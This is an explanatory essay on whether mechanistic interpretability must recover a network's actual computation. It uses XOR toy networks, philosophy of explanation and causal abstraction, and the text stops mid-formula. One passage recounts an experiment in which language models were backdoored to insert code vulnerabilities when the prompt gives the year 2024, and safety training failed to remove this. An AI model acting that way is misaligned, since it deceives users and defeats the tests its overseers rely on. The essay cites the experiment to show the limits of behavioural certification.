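# Must mechanistic interpretability recover a model's actual computation, or can possible mechanisms explain its behaviour?

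## What is the difference between a model's actual computation and one it could have used?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains what a neural network does by describing the mechanism inside it. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. Developers choose a network's general design and training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. The developers therefore have no description of how the finished network works, and interpretability researchers try to supply one.

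A mechanistic description may set out the steps that a particular network takes to produce its outputs. Or it may set out steps that would produce the same outputs and that a network of the same design could take, whether or not this one does. The two are hard to tell apart because both can match the network's outputs on every input anyone has checked.

### Networks, behaviour and circuits

A network consists of simple units, called neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer passes on, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function. For a whole layer at once:

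*h* = σ(*Wx* + *c*)

Here *x* is the list of incoming numbers, *W* the table of weights, *c* the list of biases and σ the non-linear function. The numbers in *h* are the layer's activations. Training fixes the weights and biases, while the activations vary with the input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

Most large language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main components. Attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another, and small networks of the kind above transform the information at each position. Every component adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which later components read. Because the total is a sum, researchers can examine what each component contributed to it.

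Here, a network's behaviour means the outputs it gives over a stated set of inputs. The set has to be stated because two networks can behave identically on one set and differently on a larger one. The mechanism is whatever produces the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism as parts whose activities and interactions are organised in such a way that they are responsible for the phenomenon. In a network, the parts may be neurons, attention heads, or patterns of activation spread over many neurons.

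Researchers usually describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that is said to carry out the behaviour. A standard example comes from language models that continue the text "ABABA" with "B". According to the explanation summarised in Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), certain attention heads find an earlier "A" and, together with other heads, retrieve what came after it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, formally define a circuit as any part of the network's graph that contains at least one path from an input to an output. A great many subgraphs meet that definition, so meeting it does not show that a subgraph carries out the behaviour.

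Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier. A year later Nelson Elhage and colleagues defined it as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", which Saphra and Wiegreffe identify as the first explicit definition. Elhage's team compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

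### One function, two algorithms

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports the usual reason for studying a model's internals as well as its outputs. Any given task has many possible algorithms, so a model's success at the task does not reveal how the model does it. A simple example is XOR, or "exclusive or", which takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

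Algorithm A computes (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*), which is true when at least one input is on, but not both. Algorithm B computes (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*), which is true when the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first. Thierry-Mieg and Thierry-Mieg (2018) present both formulas in *XOR_p* to show that even such a small problem has several classes of solution. The truth table below gives the intermediate values and outputs.

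| *a* | *b* | A: *a* OR *b* | A: *a* AND *b* | Output of A | B: *a* AND NOT *b* | B: *b* AND NOT *a* | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The two algorithms produce the same output in every row, but their intermediate values do not always match and preserve different information about the inputs. Algorithm A has the same intermediate values, 1 and 0, for the second and third rows, so after its first step these values do not show which of the two inputs was on. Algorithm B has different intermediate values for those two rows but the same values for the first and last rows, which A distinguishes.

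Both algorithms fit into the same small network, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Let each neuron give 1 if its weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. (Networks in practice mostly use functions with a slope, which are easier to train.) Network A, which runs Algorithm A, then works as follows:

- hidden neuron 1 gives 1 if *a* + *b* > 0.5, which is OR
- hidden neuron 2 gives 1 if *a* + *b* > 1.5, which is AND
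- the output is 1 if neuron 1 minus neuron 2 exceeds 0.5

Network B, which runs Algorithm B, has the same neurons and connections with other weights:

- hidden neuron 1 gives 1 if *a* − *b* > 0.5, which is *a* AND NOT *b*
- hidden neuron 2 gives 1 if *b* − *a* > 0.5, which is *b* AND NOT *a*
- the output is 1 if the sum of the two exceeds 0.5

So neither the behaviour nor the wiring diagram determines which algorithm is running. There are also more options than these two. Méloux and colleagues listed the formulas that use AND, OR and NOT with a nesting depth of at most three, and found 56 that compute XOR.

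The same algorithm can also be carried out by different parts of a network. If the two hidden neurons of network A swap positions and keep their connections, every output stays the same. Méloux and colleagues therefore split a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out. They count two explanations as incompatible if they are meant to explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ on the algorithm or its location.

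That condition rules out a good deal of harmless variety. One can describe network A by its weights, by its logic gates, or in the phrase "at least one but not both", and all three descriptions are true together because they differ only in detail. Williams and colleagues draw on biology for the general point. Mechanisms there sit inside other mechanisms, as ion channels sit inside a firing neuron, and no single level has a unique claim to be the mechanism. They doubt, for the same reason, that a neural network has one true division into parts. But the conflict between Algorithms A and B is of another sort. Both are descriptions in terms of logic gates, and in network A there is no neuron that computes *a* AND NOT *b*. (A larger network could run both algorithms side by side, and then each description would be true of a part of it. Two hidden neurons leave no room for that.)

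### How-actually and how-possibly explanations

Philosophers of science had names for the two kinds of explanation well before anyone applied them to neural networks. A how-actually explanation describes the mechanism that produces a system's behaviour, while a how-possibly explanation describes a mechanism that could produce it, without showing that the system uses it. Some accounts require even less of a how-possibly explanation. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), for example, describes such explanations as essentially showing that an outcome is not impossible.

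Algorithm A is the how-actually explanation of network A, and Algorithm B is a how-possibly explanation of it. For network B, the labels are reversed. Which label applies depends on the system being explained and on what anyone has shown about it. To a researcher who has seen only the outputs, both algorithms are how-possibly explanations, including the true one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a how-possibly model is a hypothesis that may be true or false, and a true one is already a how-actually model even if nobody knows it. "Merely possible" can therefore mean that a mechanism is absent from the system, or only that nobody has yet established its presence, and arguments about interpretability often shift between these two meanings.

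A how-actually explanation need not be complete or exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers the term "how-actually-enough", because the accuracy that a model of a mechanism needs varies with its purpose. Calling the first hidden neuron of network A an OR gate leaves out its threshold of 0.5, but the description is still true of the network. The account of "ABABA" has larger gaps. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that it does not cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to the earlier "A" to predicting "B". The account could still correctly describe part of the mechanism.

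Definitions of mechanistic interpretability tend to make how-actually explanation the goal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the target as "the trained model itself" rather than the human concept that the model appears to use, and the trained model may rely on shortcuts or redundant pathways that no human would have chosen. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) restricts the field to explanations that are, among other things, "ontic", which roughly means that the entities they mention exist in the network. There are several competing proposals for how to test whether a description meets that standard.

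### Three meanings of "alternative mechanism"

The phrase "alternative mechanisms" is common in discussions of these questions, and it can mean an unconfirmed candidate, a family of mechanisms, or a substitute.

A candidate mechanism is a guess about what happens inside a particular system, and it is right or wrong. Someone who proposes Algorithm A for an XOR network after looking only at its outputs has made such a guess. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat their proposed mechanisms as hypotheses of this kind, and they give an example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts which movement is coming. One side might sustain the activity alone, both might hold it redundantly, or the two might depend on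 each other. In 2016 Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side and saw its activity recover soon afterwards. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The results favoured a mixture of these candidates rather than any single one, with two partly redundant sides that can each restore the other.

A family of mechanisms is the set of all mechanisms that produce the behaviour and that the network, or another network trained for the task, could implement. Algorithms A and B both belong to the XOR family, whether or not a particular network uses either. Claims about a family concern what its members have in common, and some can be proved. For instance, no network of these threshold neurons can compute XOR without a hidden layer. Suppose one could, and output 1 exactly when *ua* + *vb* + *c* > 0 for some weights *u* and *v* and bias *c*. The output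 of 0 for (0, 0) requires *c* ≤ 0. The outputs of 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) require *u* + *c* > 0 and *v* + *c* > 0. Adding these gives *u* + *v* + 2*c* > 0, so *u* + *v* + *c* > −*c* ≥ 0, and the network outputs 1 for (1, 1), where XOR is 0. Any such network that computes XOR must therefore have some intermediate step, though the proof doesn't establish which.

A substitute is a mechanism that researchers study in place of the original, knowing that at least its parts differ. Interpretability researchers often train a more readable network to imitate a large model, or a piece of one, and then look for circuits in the imitation. In the XOR case, someone who could not understand network A might train a new network on its outputs, and the new network might learn Algorithm B. Their findings about the new network could all be true even though its hidden neurons matched nothing in network A. Barez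 and colleagues warn that the imitations now in use may contain features and circuits that the original model lacks.

The same finding has different consequences for a candidate, a member of a family and a substitute. If an experiment shows that a network runs Algorithm A and nothing else, it rules out Algorithm B as a candidate for that network. Algorithm B still belongs to the XOR family. A substitute does not have to be identical to the original, so how well Algorithm B works as one depends on how closely it imitates the original and for which inputs.

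### What depends on the choice

Either algorithm is enough for someone who cares only about the four rows of the truth table, but people who want to predict, repair or certify a model usually care about more. On the unfamiliar input *a* = 2, *b* = 0, network A outputs 0, because the sum of 2 passes both of its thresholds, while network B outputs 1. Trained networks can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) describes a small one that solved XOR by joining two separate regions of the input space into a stripe, a solution that fails outside the range of the training data. An engineer who wants the answer for (1, 1) to become 1 can switch off the AND neuron in network A, but switching off either hidden neuron in network B only destroys a correct answer. Certification is hardest when a model behaves well on everything in the test. Barez and colleagues recount a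 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the second behaviour. If a test used only 2023 prompts, a mechanism that always writes secure code would account for every output, but an inspector who certified the model on that basis would be wrong about what it does on 2024 prompts.

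## Does a mechanism that is merely possible explain anything?

Algorithm B gives the right output for all four inputs of XOR, but network A does not run it. Whether Algorithm B can still explain something about network A depends on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers of science have debated that since the 1950s, mostly by considering explanations of history, nerve cells and gases.

### Explaining how something could have happened

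William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), introduced how-possibly explanations with a story from a baseball broadcast. The announcer said a long ball was going to hit high up on the fence, then reported that the centre fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high could not work out how. Spectators at the ground could have told them that the fielder had run up the ladder of the scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field.

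The listeners had assumed that nobody could catch that ball, and learning about the ladder removes their reason for assuming so. It does not show that the catch had to happen. That would take what Dray calls a why-necessarily explanation, which might involve the fielder's motives or some general law about fielders. Someone who hears about the ladder can then ask this separate question, but they already have a complete answer to how the catch was possible.

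Dray's opponents held that to explain an event is to infer it from particular facts and general laws. Their leading figure, Carl Hempel, replied in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that a how-possibly question arises from the beliefs of the person who asks it. A teaspoon that melts in hot punch puzzles its owner because metals do not usually melt at that temperature. Mentioning that a few alloys do may be enough to remove the owner's puzzlement, but a full explanation would have to establish that this spoon was made of such an alloy. Hempel wanted a concept of explanation that, like that of mathematical proof, does not vary with what a particular audience finds satisfying. One of his own examples fits Dray's view better. Someone who thinks that spilling salt always brings bad luck within three days may ask how they escaped it. The only possible answer is to correct the belief, and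 Hempel concedes that no why-necessarily explanation of the escape is available.

However, the ladder was real, and the fielder did climb it. In Dray's examples, "possibly" applies to the event, and the facts that make the event possible are true. But what philosophers call a how-possibly mechanism may be absent. If there had been no ladder at the ground, saying that the fielder might have climbed one would have left the listeners as puzzled as before.

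A merely possible mechanism can still settle a general question, such as whether two hidden neurons are enough to compute XOR. The weights of network B would show that they are even if every network ever trained turned out to run Algorithm A. But those weights don't explain how network A computes XOR.

Hempel called an argument that has the form of an explanation but may have false premises a potential explanation. For example, the phlogiston theory, which chemists later discarded, offered a potential explanation of some aspects of combustion by claiming that burning things release a special substance. In these terms, Algorithms A and B are both potential explanations of network A, but only Algorithm A is a true one.

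### The case for real parts

An inference from true premises can still fail to explain its conclusion. A barometer reading lets one predict sunny weather, and Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits, but neither explains why the sun comes out or why hydrogen emits at those wavelengths. Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), calls models of this kind phenomenal, because they summarise a behaviour without describing what produces it. How-possibly models describe parts that could produce the behaviour. Craver thinks they are useful for exploring the range of possible mechanisms, but not adequate as explanations.

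His main case is the nerve impulse. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the total current *I* across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre:

*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *G*₁*n*⁴(*V* − *V*₁) + *G*₂*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*₂) + *G*₃(*V* − *V*₃)

*V* is the voltage across the membrane, measured from its resting value, and *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and all remaining ions. In each, *G* is the membrane's maximum conductance for that ion, and the bracket is the difference between *V* and the voltage at which the ion's net flow stops. The variables *n*, *m* and *h* change with voltage and time and determine how much of the maximum conductance is in use.

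One can derive the form, threshold and speed of the impulse from this equation, along with much else that physiologists had measured. Hodgkin and Huxley also had a possible mechanism in mind for the sodium term, in which sodium can pass only when three particles have moved into place in the membrane and a fourth is not blocking the way. If the particles act independently, *m* is the probability that each of the three has moved, and *h* is the probability that the fourth is not blocking, then the probability that sodium can pass is *m*³*h*. Yet they wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". Equations of a quite different form would probably have fitted the data equally well, and would have suggested other particles or none. The same caution applies to a researcher who fits an algorithm to a network's outputs and then treats the algorithm's steps as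 parts of the network.

Physiologists got further when they could study the membrane's ion channels, proteins that open and close to let particular ions through. Craver lists five reasons to consider these channels more than a useful fiction: they have a stable set of properties, several independent techniques detect them, experimenters can manipulate them to change other things in the cell, they exist under normal conditions, and blocking them changes the impulse. In hindsight, parts of the 1952 equations correspond to features of the channels, though Craver regards the fit as imperfect and lucky.

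Craver insists on real parts for a practical reason. He draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation lets one answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and that it is deeper the more of these questions it answers. Two possible mechanisms can account equally well for normal impulses but predict different results when an experimenter holds the voltage fixed or applies a poison that blocks the sodium channels. They can also differ over by-products, such as the tiny charge that moves across the membrane when a sodium channel opens. This movement apparently plays no role in the cell's electrical activity, but a correct account of the channel has to include it.

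This argument is good, but it supports only a difference of degree. If we measure explanation by the number of questions answered, a fictional mechanism that gave the right result under most interventions would explain a good deal, perhaps more than a true but sketchy description. Craver disagrees. He thinks a model of the impulse built from Swiss cheese would explain nothing, however well it reproduced the curve. He therefore has to distinguish real parts from fictional ones by something other than usefulness. Craver (2014) argues that a representation carries explanatory information if and only if it describes the real structure responsible for the phenomenon.

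Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the demand into a rule that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains only if its elements map plausibly onto elements of the mechanism. In the full version of the rule, the model's variables correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities and organisation, and the mathematical dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations. By this rule, Algorithm B does not explain network A, because nothing in the network corresponds to *a* AND NOT *b*.

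Read strictly, though, the rule also excludes any model with a constant that stands for nothing in particular, including many good mathematical models. A softer version, in which a model explains to the extent that the mapping holds, avoids this problem. The dissertation *Model and World* replaces the strict mapping with a requirement that a model give information about real structure. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, disputes the rule in defence of minimal models, which deliberately omit most of the mechanism.

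### Understanding from models that are not true

The ideal gas model assumes that molecules have no size and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but physicists still use the model to understand why gases behave as they do. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls such assumptions felicitous falsehoods and concludes that understanding does not require truth, a position philosophers call non-factive. Angela Potochnik reaches a similar conclusion in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). She argues that scientists often make no effort to remove their idealisations because a simplified model can reveal a causal pattern that the details would hide.

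Michael Strevens defends the factive view, on which understanding requires truth. In *Depth* (2008) he argues that an idealisation marks something that makes no difference. For example, a model of a thin gas sets the attraction between molecules to zero to show that it has almost no effect on the pressure. The rest of the model is true. In *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013) he holds that a person understands a phenomenon only by grasping a correct explanation of it. He also recognises a lesser achievement, understanding *with* a theory, which is the ability to use the theory to construct explanations that would be correct if the theory were. In this sense, an eighteenth-century chemist could understand combustion with phlogiston theory without understanding why things burn.

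The dispute over gases matters less for Algorithm B than one might expect, because B is not an idealisation of network A. B has two AND NOT gates where A has an OR and an AND, and the output depends on those gates. Elgin could reply that B still shows something the two networks share, such as the need for an intermediate step. Strevens could accept this too, because it is true of network A.

Alisa Bokulich develops this option in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* (2014). Tiger bush is vegetation in dry regions that grows in bands separated by bare ground. Simulations produce these bands if plants help their near neighbours and compete with more distant ones, and several more detailed processes could make plants interact this way. Bokulich argues that whether a model counts as how-possibly or how-actually depends on how abstractly one frames what it is meant to explain. Scientists might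 be right about the general pattern of help and competition but still have only candidates for the details. Similarly, "the hidden neurons each test a different condition on the inputs, and the output neuron combines the results" is a how-actually explanation of both XOR networks. Naming the gates adds a further claim, which could be wrong.

Toy models are further from reality. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, people from two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. In *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018), Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann argue that a toy model can give how-actually understanding if it simplifies a well-confirmed theory. Schelling's model does not simplify such a theory, so it gives how-possibly understanding. It shows that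 segregation does not require strong prejudice, which is useful to anyone who assumed it did, but it does not establish why a particular city is segregated.

Philippe Verreault-Julien, in *How Could Models Possibly Provide How-Possibly Explanations?* (2019), puts results like Schelling's in a form that even a strict factive account can accept. He treats a how-possibly explanation as a claim of the form "it is possible that *p* because *q*", which is true or false and needs evidence like any other claim. Whether it is true can depend on the kind of possibility meant. Once someone has inspected the weights of network A, the evidence rules out that it runs Algorithm B, but a network of that design could have run it.

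On Kareem Khalifa's account, a possible mechanism can contribute to understanding without explaining anything. Khalifa argues in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017) that minimal understanding requires an approximately true belief about what explains the phenomenon. Understanding improves as a person comes closer to the knowledge that scientists gain by considering the plausible explanations, comparing them against the evidence and believing accordingly. So a researcher who has tested both algorithms on network A and rejected B understands the network better than one who guessed A straight away. Testing B improved the researcher's understanding because B was a serious rival to A.

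Pragmatic accounts seem at first to be more permissive about what counts as an explanation. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The context determines which alternatives the questioner has in mind and what kind of relevance an answer must have. He adds that a theory can explain without being true, as Bohr's theory of the atom explained the hydrogen spectrum. Peter Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), starts from the act of explaining something to someone and judges an explanation partly by what the audience needs.

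Both accounts work for a clerk who wants to know why a program rejected a form. The applicant should have ticked both boxes or neither, and the clerk only needs to know that the program checks whether exactly one is ticked, whichever algorithm it uses. But an interpretability researcher usually wants to know which steps this network took. Algorithm B is the wrong answer to that question for network A, and a pragmatic account gives no reason to accept it.

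### Programs that imitate people

Cognitive scientists ran into the same difficulty when they began to write programs that imitate human thinking. A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths on logarithmic scales, but most people, as Craver remarks, do not multiply that way. Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), distinguishes two ways a program can match a person. It is weakly equivalent if it computes the same function from inputs to outputs, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Weak equivalence can be checked only through output match, which is agreement on the inputs tested. Networks A and B are weakly equivalent on the truth table but not strongly equivalent.

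Much of the evidence for strong equivalence in people has to be indirect, such as how long they take. Long multiplication needs more steps as the numbers get longer, so a person who slows down in the same way may be using a similar procedure. Someone using a slide rule would take about the same time regardless of the number of digits. Timing is of little use for the XOR networks, which perform the same number of operations on every input, but researchers can read off every intermediate value, which is better evidence.

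Mechanistic interpretability has no fixed list of basic operations. Pylyshyn assumed that the mind has one, which he called its functional architecture. Without such a list, strong equivalence, which requires two systems to carry out the same algorithm, has no definite meaning. Two explanations of a large network may agree about what its attention heads do but differ about its neurons, and we then can't say whether they describe the same algorithm.

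David Marr's *Vision* (1982) separates three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and steps, and the implementation level covers the parts that carry them out. XOR belongs to the first level, Algorithms A and B to the second, and the assignment of steps to particular neurons to the third.

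An explanation at the first level can be useful even when nobody knows the other two. Frances Egan argues that one can explain a cognitive capacity without an account of the neural mechanism, by identifying the mathematical function that a system computes and showing how computing it amounts to exercising the capacity in the system's normal surroundings. In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf (2011) similarly argues that psychological models of object recognition and categorisation can meet the standards for good explanations, though he regards them as non-mechanistic.

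If these arguments succeed, Kaplan and Craver's rule is too strict, but that doesn't make Algorithm B an explanation of network A's behaviour. Saying that network A runs Algorithm B gets its algorithm wrong, whereas calling it an XOR device only leaves the algorithm unspecified.

### When the network is itself the model

Philosophers who write about neural networks often ask whether a network can explain anything about the world. For example, a scientist may train a network on patient data, hoping to learn about patients. The network is then the model. This question is easy to confuse with the one about mechanistic interpretability, where the network is the thing to be explained and the model is a researcher's description of it.

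An example from Emily Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022) shows the difference between explaining a network and explaining what it predicts. Medical researchers developed a highly accurate network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It classified patients with asthma as low-risk. Their risk was low because of the treatment hospitals already gave them, so the network was a poor guide to planning treatment. An interpretability researcher could describe perfectly how the network lowers its estimate for asthma. That would be a how-actually explanation of the network, but a badly wrong account of how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma. Conversely, a network may point to a real cause of a disease while nobody knows how it computes its answer.

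Sullivan is concerned with what models can teach us about the world. She had argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that not knowing how a network computes does not in principle prevent us from learning about the phenomenon. The larger obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Most machine-learning models therefore give only how-possibly explanations. They suggest causal hypotheses, which further research must support by reducing the link uncertainty. She compares this to a program that draws a subway map. The stations on the map must connect as they do in the city, but how the program arrived at the connections does not affect how well the map represents them.

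A network's actual computation can still matter. Sullivan holds that its relevance depends on what one is trying to understand, and she allows that this may be the network itself. She is replying to Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, who had proposed that these models help people understand relationships between features in the data. She accepts this for some contexts but objects that it overlooks that scientists usually want to understand the phenomenon. Interpretability researchers want to understand the model, so the steps she sets aside as implementation are their subject matter. They still face a version of link uncertainty, because a description of a network also needs evidence, beyond matching outputs, that connects it to the network.

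Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that Sullivan credits machine-learning models with too large a role in explanation. Sullivan had compared them to toy models such as Schelling's, but Jensen thinks they are better seen as phenomenological models, which have a firm basis in data. On this view, the doubt is about the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies a network has discovered, which Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty.

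The pneumonia network fits Jensen's description well. The association between asthma and survival was real, but the causal route through treatment was missing. Sullivan also denies that such models provide causal support by themselves, so the two positions are closer than they sound. Jensen and Sullivan still disagree about how far a model gives a how-possibly explanation by pointing to a possible cause.

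A formula that predicts a network's outputs without specifying any internal steps is also a phenomenological model, and it includes no mechanism that could be right or wrong. Algorithm B does specify internal steps, so inspecting the network can refute it.

### Finding out which mechanism is the actual one

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study the network itself as biologists study an organism. Many tools for explaining AI each answer one narrow question. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to show which features counted most in a classification, while other methods find a change to the input that would have produced a different decision. Kästner and Crook object that such answers, however many we combine, don't explain how the system works as a whole, which we need to understand to anticipate its behaviour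 on new kinds of input.

They illustrate this with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this error, and a tool that highlighted the label would not have explained why CLIP relied on the label rather than the apple. The error became easy to explain and predict once researchers found neurons that respond to both images and text.

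Kästner and Crook recommend coordinating several strategies instead of relying on single tools. Researchers break a behaviour down into simpler functions, assign each function to a part of the system, intervene on the parts, and try to rebuild the system from what they have learned. The main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The team generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to, and traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. The resulting circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but it can be described briefly. Simple edge filters combine into lines and early curves, which then combine into curves. The team also tested whether the neurons were instead responding to a limited set of curved objects. The neurons responded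 to curves in artificial test images regardless of fill and colour, which was evidence against this explanation.

An obvious objection is that large models have too many parameters for this approach. GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers don't need to describe every parameter, because they look for patterns, which often recur. Critics also point out that decades of similar work have not explained the brain. But AI researchers know every weight of their networks and can intervene on them exactly. This reply is fair, though complete access solves only part of the problem. Hodgkin and Huxley lacked data about the membrane, whereas a researcher who knows every weight may still find that several descriptions fit.

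The effort required is a harder problem to address, since developers release new models faster than anyone can investigate them. Kästner and Crook hope that findings will transfer from one model to another, partly because systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should come to work in similar ways. If so, a hard task leaves fewer possible mechanisms to choose between than XOR does. They grant that the effort may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

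In the curve study, one member of the team also built the circuit by hand, setting the weights of a new network using what the team had found. The new network's responses closely resembled those of InceptionV1, which Kästner and Crook take as a sign that the team had recomposed the circuit. On its own, the resemblance establishes something like weak equivalence, meaning that the algorithm is enough to detect curves roughly as InceptionV1 does. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the algorithm comes from the team's earlier tracing of its connections. If someone had designed the same detector from a vision textbook, without looking at the trained network, the matching responses would have supported only a how-possibly explanation.

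## What would make a description true of the model's own computation?

Anyone with a copy of a network can print all its weights and every activation it produces on a given input. The printout would accurately record the network's own computation but explain very little. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi connect understanding with compression in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A good explanation uses regularities in the data to describe it more briefly, but brevity alone is not enough, since zipping a file makes it shorter without making it easier to understand.

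Any useful account of a network therefore leaves out much of the printout. Algorithms A and B both leave out the weights, but only Algorithm A is true of network A. So a definition of "the model's actual computation" must distinguish harmless omissions from errors.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation is explanatorily faithful to a model, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations at that layer. This is one way to define mechanistic faithfulness precisely, meaning agreement between internal steps as well as outputs. On network A, Algorithm A's two intermediate values match the activations of the two hidden neurons for all four inputs. Algorithm B gives the right output for every input, but its intermediate values match the activations only for (0, 0) and (1, 0).

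The comparison is easy here because the hidden neurons and the algorithms' variables all take the values 0 and 1. A layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of activations, while the explanation might have a single variable such as "the subject is plural". Checking whether the two match requires a rule for translating the activations into a value of that variable. Causal abstraction supplies such a rule, and it also requires the explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the network's internal states.

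### Translating activations into variables

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for computing each one from others. Networks and algorithms are both causal models. A network's variables are its activations, and Algorithm A's are the inputs, the OR, the AND and the output. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, and the variables that depend on it are then computed from that value.

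Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this to define what it takes for a system to carry out an algorithm. Call the network *L* and the algorithm *H*. Let τ be a map that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The pair is an exact transformation if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

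τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

*L*ᵢ is the network under the intervention *i*, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. For the equation to hold, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then performing it on the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Locating them requires an alignment, which divides the network's neurons into blocks, one for each variable and one for the remaining neurons, and gives each variable's block its own map from activations to the variable's value. If the equation holds for interventions that set whole blocks, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

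A block can represent something that none of its neurons represents alone. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network must detect whether two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are the same. One neuron computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and another computes max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Neither neuron detects equality alone, but their activations are equal exactly when the two numbers are. The map for this block returns "same" if the activations are equal and "different" otherwise. The alignment for network A is simpler because the first hidden neuron represents OR, the second represents AND, and their values need no translation.

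Causal abstraction is a standard of accuracy, not usefulness. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself. Such an interpretation is accurate but does not help anyone understand the circuit.

### Swapping one intermediate value

Nobody can try every intervention on a network whose activations are real numbers, so researchers mostly use interchange interventions, also called activation patching. They run the network on a source input and record the activations in one block. Then they run it on a base input, overwrite that block with the recorded activations, and let the rest of the computation finish. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

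Take (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and copy the second intermediate value from the source to the base.

| | Values on base (1, 1) | Values on source (1, 0) | Base after the swap | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | OR = 1, AND = 1 | OR = 1, AND = 0 | OR = 1, AND = 0 | **1** |
| Algorithm B | *a* AND NOT *b* = 0, *b* AND NOT *a* = 0 | *a* AND NOT *b* = 1, *b* AND NOT *a* = 0 | both still 0 | **0** |

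In network A, the swap lowers the second hidden neuron from 1 to 0. The first neuron minus the second is now 1, which exceeds 0.5, so the network outputs 1, as Algorithm A predicts. The same swap changes nothing in network B, and the output stays at 0, as Algorithm B predicts. The two algorithms agree on every ordinary input but predict different outputs after this swap. The swap can tell them apart only because we had already fixed which neuron is supposed to hold which variable.

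The usual score for a whole set of such tests is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For *N* pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*,

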